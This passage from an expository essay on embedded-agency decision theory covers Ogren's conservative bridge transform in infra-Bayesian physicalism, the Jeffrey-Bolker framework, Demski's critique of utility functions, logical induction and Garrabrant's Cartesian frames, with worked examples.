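Ogren removes the monotonicity principle with a version of the simple repair, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. He calls the original transform *liberal* and replaces it with a *conservative* one. The conservative transform starts with the members of the liberal transform in which the world determines as few facts about programs as possible. It then adds whatever is needed to keep the agent from knowing an output that the world hasn't determined. In the example with one program and a lamp, every remaining complete distribution gives a probability of exactly 0.5 that the program doesn't run. The liberal transform allowed any probability from 0 to 0.5.

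The agent can now believe that the world isn't running $Q$, so the designers' original losses of 5 and 0 work as intended. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies, not only the best-off one.

The revision also affects how the agent thinks. To predict how someone would react to torture, an agent could simulate that person in detail, but the simulation might suffer. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent could never count this suffering as a harm. Under Ogren's version, it can count the suffering as a loss and rely on a rough estimate instead. He adds that too much caution about simulations could keep an agent from learning, so designers might have to exempt those run on one trusted computer.

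Ogren also characterizes the beliefs that the conservative transform can produce, which he calls *computationalist hypotheses*. Their main requirement is that if the physical world is consistent with several computational universes, any of them might be correct. For example, the agent can't know that 7×9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. Ogren proves that mixing computationalist hypotheses, or taking what they have in common, gives another computationalist hypothesis. He regards these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

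The conservative transform has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible outputs, and the agent knows nothing about how they are related. Under the conservative transform, the agent is certain that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had just ruled out. The liberal transform avoids this reversal because it never rules out that the program is running.

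So total ignorance about whether physics depends on a program turns into confidence that it doesn't. Kosoy accepts the revision but thinks the old principle is still right about something in learning. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding something that depends on it, but evidence alone can never make the agent confident that a program isn't running anywhere.

### Quantum physics

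The original theory assumed that a physical hypothesis is a belief about definite states, which doesn't fit quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later applied the bridge transform to a quantum universe that includes the agent. The agent has no opinion about its own policy. For each policy, the standard quantum rule gives the probabilities for every measurable quantity, and the hypothesis assumes nothing about how different quantities are correlated. The transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which copies of it exist, each with different observations. The post describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation.

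This is relevant to Finney's worry about how much information it takes to specify one branch. A physicalist agent considers which of its possible histories the whole universe runs, without specifying a branch.

### Learning and the missing ideal agent

Solomonoff induction has a proven bound on its errors. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no comparable result, which Ogren calls the biggest hole in the theory. Kosoy and Appel expected physicalist agents to learn faster because their hypotheses are shorter, but they proved only basic properties of the bridge transform. A proof about learning speed would usually establish a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse the agent does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

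One obstacle is *traps*, actions whose consequences the agent can't undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two example environments. In one, a certain first move leads to heaven forever and any other move leads to hell, while in the other the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and the agent can't find out which one it is in without risking hell. According to the post, neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about traps.

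Kosoy has since proposed that a physicalist agent should learn about mathematics instead of physics. The agent would first run experiments on a computer with no access to the outside world, to find out what various programs output. It would then write the program that acts in the world. If we ignore the physical side effects of calculation, such as the agent overheating from thinking too long, a mistaken calculation does no lasting harm, so traps don't arise in the first phase. The agent would still rely on its prior for beliefs about the physical universe. Kosoy's proposal defines successful learning but doesn't include a proof that an agent can achieve it.

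The theory also has no equivalent of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel define the *physicalist intelligence* of a program $G$ by comparing it with policies drawn at random from a fixed baseline:

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr\big[\text{Loss}(\pi) \le \text{Loss}(G)\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G$, $G$ scores 10 bits. A perfect agent in AIXI's sense would be uncomputable, so it would have no source code. But a physicalist agent needs source code to find itself in the world, and the score is undefined without it. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs with arbitrarily high scores exist. Such a program could obtain a copy of its own code by a standard programming trick, then search all policies for a nearly optimal one. To prove this, they would first have to extend the theory from finite lifetimes and finite lists of programs to infinite ones.

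Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI's universal prior is no substitute for infra-Bayesian physicalism, even though it gives some weight to every computable way of predicting percepts, including a physicalist one. Their reason is that a physicalist way of predicting percepts has to include the source code of the agent it locates, and AIXI has none. For computable agents, they cite a result that an agent's intelligence under the universal prior can't exceed the length of its shortest description. A highly intelligent agent's code is therefore long, and the prior gives very little weight to a hypothesis containing it. The agent could still come to accept physicalism, but only after a great deal of evidence.

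Conversely, translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the agent's source code, so a physicalist agent would initially give little weight to the idea that it stands outside the physical world. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own code, so that including the code would add almost nothing to a hypothesis's length. For selfish agents, this might make the two kinds of prior roughly equivalent.

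## Does an agent need beliefs about complete worlds?

AIXI's hypotheses generate whole series of percepts, and those of most world-based agents describe whole worlds. Demski and Garrabrant, like Kosoy, raise the difficulty that an agent inside a world is too small to hold a full model of it. Such a model would also have to include the agent itself, down to the memory that stores the model.

We can make part of this precise by counting. A robot with 20 bits of memory has about a million memory states. A room containing this robot and 20 switches has about a trillion states, so the robot can't have a separate memory state for each state of the room.

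This doesn't rule out every complete model, because a short program can generate a large world. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions. It would then have the right model but could work out only some of its implications. That is still a problem for Bayes's rule, which requires each hypothesis to give a definite probability to each observation.

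If the agent instead leaves the true world out of its hypotheses, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that the probability of heads is 0.4, and that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent will forever swing between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

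A third kind of agent starts with beliefs about single events or sentences, such as "the lamp is on", and never has to combine them into a complete world.

### A probability and a desirability for every event

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory of this kind in the 1960s. In standard probability theory, we begin with complete possibilities and define events as sets of them. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework begins with the events. If $X$ and $Y$ are events, so are "$X$ and $Y$", "$X$ or $Y$" and "not $X$". A world would be an event so specific that it settles every question, and Bolker's axioms assume that no such event exists, because we can always add more detail.

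Each event has a probability $P$ and a desirability $U$, which measures how good it would be to learn that the event is true. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both happen, one rule links the two quantities:

$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

For example, an agent might care about a lamp mainly because people read by it:

| Event | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
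| the lamp is on and someone is reading | 0.3 | 10 |
| the lamp is on and nobody is reading | 0.2 | 5 |
| the lamp is on | 0.5 | (3 + 1) / 0.5 = 8 |
| the lamp is off | 0.5 | 2 |
| the lamp is on or off | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

We could split the first row by what the person is reading, then split the resulting rows again. The averages would have to agree at every level, but the agent can use the value of 8 without reaching a bottom level.

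The framework is well established in philosophy. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses a 2017 book by Richard Bradley that uses the framework to reorganize all of decision theory.

The agent's actions are events too, so the agent compares the desirability of "I press the switch" with that of "I leave it alone". This makes the theory evidential, so its agent would leave the kitten alone in the earlier parasite example. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, notes that Bolker's work gives evidential decision theory a foundation that causal decision theory had lacked. That foundation is a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had probabilities and values of the right kind. Joyce set out to prove one for the causal theory.

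The averaging rule also can't determine the desirability of an event with probability 0, so an agent that is certain which action it will take still has to divide zero by zero to evaluate the others.

### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses this framework to oppose a view he calls *reductive utility*, which has three parts:

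- A rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe.
- Its preferences come from a utility function that gives each configuration a number.
- A program can calculate that number, to any precision we like, from a description of the configuration.

Demski rejects all three. On the view he rejects, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function has to include a procedure that detects beauty in arrangements of quarks. In his alternative, the agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, and its beliefs about one are no more basic than its beliefs about the other. The agent can value "the lamp is on" directly and keep that value when it learns about atoms.

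He argues against the third part with an example. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and 0s on all other days. Suppose a program could calculate the utility of every such world to within 1. Given the string of all 0s, it would have to print a number near −10 after reading finitely many digits, say 500. But it would then print the same number for the world whose only 1 is in position 501, where the utility is 10. So no program can calculate this utility function.

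An agent that values events doesn't have to examine the whole string. It needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can update every day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for never pushing it, 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on:

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
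| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Each figure takes a line of arithmetic. Pushing the button now is worth 10 for certain, so this agent would push it immediately.

### Replies to Demski

Kosoy reviewed Demski's post and agreed that tying values to microscopic physics is a real problem. But she considers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the desirability of those events, and would include a proof that such an agent does well. She adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism already handles changes in physics and keeps a utility function, although it requires accepting the monotonicity principle.

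She also argues that the example works only because Demski chose convenient probabilities. Suppose someone picks a random program at the start, and the agent pushes the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite series of days. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can calculate, so the difficulty is now in the probabilities instead of the utility function.

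She also objects that preferences like these may leave the agent without a best policy, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example of an agent that always gains by waiting. Demski replies that we could require a limit on the agent's losses instead of a best policy. He wants to allow as many consistent preferences as possible, so that the theory doesn't exclude ones that people have.

Another reader thought the example depended on a badly chosen set of worlds. If we care only about whether the agent ever pushes the button, the reader argued, we can use two possibilities, "ever" and "never", and the utility function is trivial to calculate. Demski answered that the agent sees only one day at a time, so its beliefs need a finer set of possibilities. This is a good answer if the utility function and the beliefs must share one set of worlds. The reader was willing to use a different set for each, which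 already gives up part of reductive utility.

### Prices for sentences

The agent in the table could calculate its probabilities exactly, but an agent that knows the laws of its world may be unable to work out their consequences. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance, because it requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

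Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard for reasoners that haven't worked everything out. It treats probabilities as prices:

1. A theorem prover runs in the background and adds to its list of proven sentences each day.
2. On day $n$, the reasoner gives each sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
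3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out, where "reasonably fast" means that its running time on day $n$ is at most a polynomial in $n$.
4. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner's price for "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents for every $n$. A trader can sell one share a day. About one share in ten pays $1, so the trader earns about 10 cents a day, or about $100 in 1,000 days. These profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices can't stay at 20 cents. If no fast method predicts the digits, the prices approach 10 cents.

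The same reasoning applies to any pattern that a fast program can exploit. If such a program lists one true theorem a day, the inductor's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1$ as $n$ grows, even if the prover will take centuries to reach that theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover, and that its price for each sentence converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

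A logical inductor can also predict percepts. We can add sentences such as "the 5th bit is 1", about which the prover knows nothing. If $P_\infty(x)$ is the final price of the statement that the bits begin with $x$, then for some positive constant $C$,

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\,\xi(x)$$

where $\xi$ is Solomonoff's universal prior. So with unlimited time to think, the inductor gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. Percepts are then one subject among many. The same reasoner can have beliefs about whether a certain program, when it simulates the lamp room, ever turns the lamp on.

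### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so its language includes sentences about its own prices. One such sentence, "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", is a version of the liar paradox. A price below 50 cents makes the sentence true, so the price should rise, but a price of 50 cents or more makes it false, so the price should fall. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents, getting so close that the inductor can't determine which side of 50 cents it is on. The result resembles a reflective oracle's coin flip, but a real program can produce it.

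The inductor also has beliefs about its later prices. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects to give on any later day. This alone is weak evidence that it trusts its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that an inductor could satisfy this condition while expecting its later self to reject true sentences and accept false ones. If it gives a sentence a 50% chance of being true, the later price it expects is still 50 cents.

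We might therefore ask for a stronger rule: if the inductor learns that its later price for a sentence will be above $p$, it should now give the sentence a probability of at least $p$. But this rule fails for the liar sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below $p$". If the inductor learns that its later price will be above $p$, it has learned that the sentence is false.

The theorem avoids this by blurring the threshold. Let $T$ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Let $H$ be 0 when the later price is at most $p$, and let it rise steadily to 1 as the price goes from $p$ to slightly above it. If $\mathbb{E}_n$ is what the inductor expects on day $n$, then

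$$\mathbb{E}_n[T \cdot H] \gtrsim p\;\mathbb{E}_n[H]$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and the inductor expects $H$ to be 0.4, then it expects $T \cdot H$ to be at least about 0.36. So it trusts that sentences it will later be 90% sure of are true at least 90% of the time. The liar no longer causes trouble, because its later price stays so close to $p$ that $H$ is almost 0.

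Ordinary logic can't provide this kind of trust, because Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong, consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. A logical inductor avoids this limit by using high probabilities instead of proof and by allowing errors that vanish over time.

### Why a logical inductor is not an agent

Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. It also uses its resources inefficiently. Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes, so a robot that has to act today has no guarantee about the probabilities the algorithm gives today.

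If we build an agent around it anyway, Demski suggests replacing the utility function with a quantity that has a definite value, even though the agent may never be able to calculate it. The market can still estimate that value. If the quantity $X$ is between 0 and 1, its expected value is roughly the average price of the sentences "$X > 0$", "$X > 1/k$", "$X > 2/k$" and so on up to "$X > (k-1)/k$". The agent could then choose the action with the highest expected value.

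To compare actions, though, the agent has to estimate the consequences of actions it won't take. Traders can bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10, but if it always takes the $5, those bets never pay out, so traders lose no money by being wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases, so the five-and-ten problem remains open.

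Demski also points out that the agent might put off pushing the button forever if waiting has some benefit. Some programs run forever, but the theorem prover can never prove that they do. The inductor learns not to expect such a program to halt within any number of steps that it can calculate in advance, but the probability it assigns to the program eventually halting stays above zero. Similarly, an agent could keep believing that it will push the button someday, and no proof or observation would ever show that it was wrong.

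The goal also needs a source. Shares in "utility" could pay out small rewards as the rewards arrive, but then the agent would be valuing its percepts again. Demski notes that the shares could also trade without ever paying out, like collector's items. The market would keep their prices consistent with one another, but that wouldn't be enough to connect the prices to what the designers want.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's paper, doubts that ideals like logical induction can guide real agents at all. The commenter argues that logical induction, like Solomonoff's method, does well by combining every practical strategy, but that the combination is itself impractical. A strong chess player makes moves similar to those of someone who consults every player in the world and weighs their advice by past results, but doesn't choose them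 that way. Another commenter replied that searching every possible continuation in chess is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. A shortened version of an ideal method can therefore be useful, but someone would still have to find one that works for logical induction.

### Drawing the boundary as a table

Logical induction leaves open which facts are up to the agent. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, makes that the starting point. A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function

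$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

that gives the world resulting from each pair. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds in the cells. The frame shows what the agent *could* do. It doesn't specify what the agent will do, or what it should.

Suppose that the robot in the lamp room has two arms. The left one works the switch and the right one can put the photo over the camera. We can draw the boundary around the left arm and its controller, so that the right arm is part of the environment:

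| Left arm | Right arm leaves the camera clear | Right arm covers the camera |
|---|---|---|
| turns the lamp on | lit, clear | lit, covered |
| leaves the lamp off | dark, clear | dark, covered |

Or we can draw it around the whole robot:

| Whole robot | The rest of the room |
|---|---|
| turns the lamp on, leaves the camera clear | lit, clear |
| turns the lamp on, covers the camera | lit, covered |
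| leaves the lamp off, leaves the camera clear | dark, clear |
| leaves the lamp off, covers the camera | dark, covered |

Both tables contain the same four worlds, and those worlds don't determine which table is correct. But the tables differ about what the agent can control. Garrabrant says that an agent controls a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The camera gives a percept of 1 if the lamp is lit or the photo covers the lens. The whole robot controls this percept because it can leave the lamp dark and the camera clear, but the left arm alone doesn't, because the right arm can always produce a 1.

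What the agent can observe also depends on the boundary. In this framework, an agent can observe a fact if it can choose different options depending on whether the fact is true. If we add the rows "turn the lamp on only if the camera is covered" and "turn it on only if the camera is clear" to the first table, the left arm can observe the photo, but the whole robot can't, because the photo is part of what it chooses.

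Garrabrant proves that, if the environment has at least one option, an agent cannot both control and observe the same fact. Suppose the left arm controlled the lamp and could also observe whether it was lit. It would then have the option "leave the lamp off if it is lit, and turn it on if it is off", but no world could result from that option.

The cells don't have to hold complete worlds. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, show how to pass from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one by relabeling the cells. If we keep only the percept, the first table becomes:

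| Left arm | Camera clear | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| turns the lamp on | 1 | 1 |
| leaves the lamp off | 0 | 1 |

If we keep only the lamp's state, the two columns become identical and we can merge them. A table about percepts and a table about the lamp are then two summaries of the same frame. We can choose either without deciding how much detail a complete world would have.

A frame also supplies counterfactuals. To see what would have happened had the agent acted differently, we stay in the same column and read another row. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes finding such a division of the world as the main problem of decision theory. Our tables don't solve that problem, because we chose the rows and columns ourselves. An agent that reasons about its own source code would still have to find them.

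He also argues that some useful boundaries don't follow physical objects, as when an agent's environment contains predictions of it. The building with two identical robots is a similar case. The lamp in its hall lights only if both robots press their buttons, and we can fill the cells with the total value. If the agent is one robot's body, the table has four cells:

| This robot | The copy presses | The copy doesn't press |
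|---|---|---|
| presses | 8 | −1 |
| doesn't press | −1 | 0 |

If the agent is the program that both robots run, there are only two:

| The program's output | The rest of the building |
|---|---|
| press | 8 |
| don't press | 0 |

The first table fits the agent that treated its copy's action as fixed, and the second fits the UDT agent. Both are valid Cartesian frames, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.
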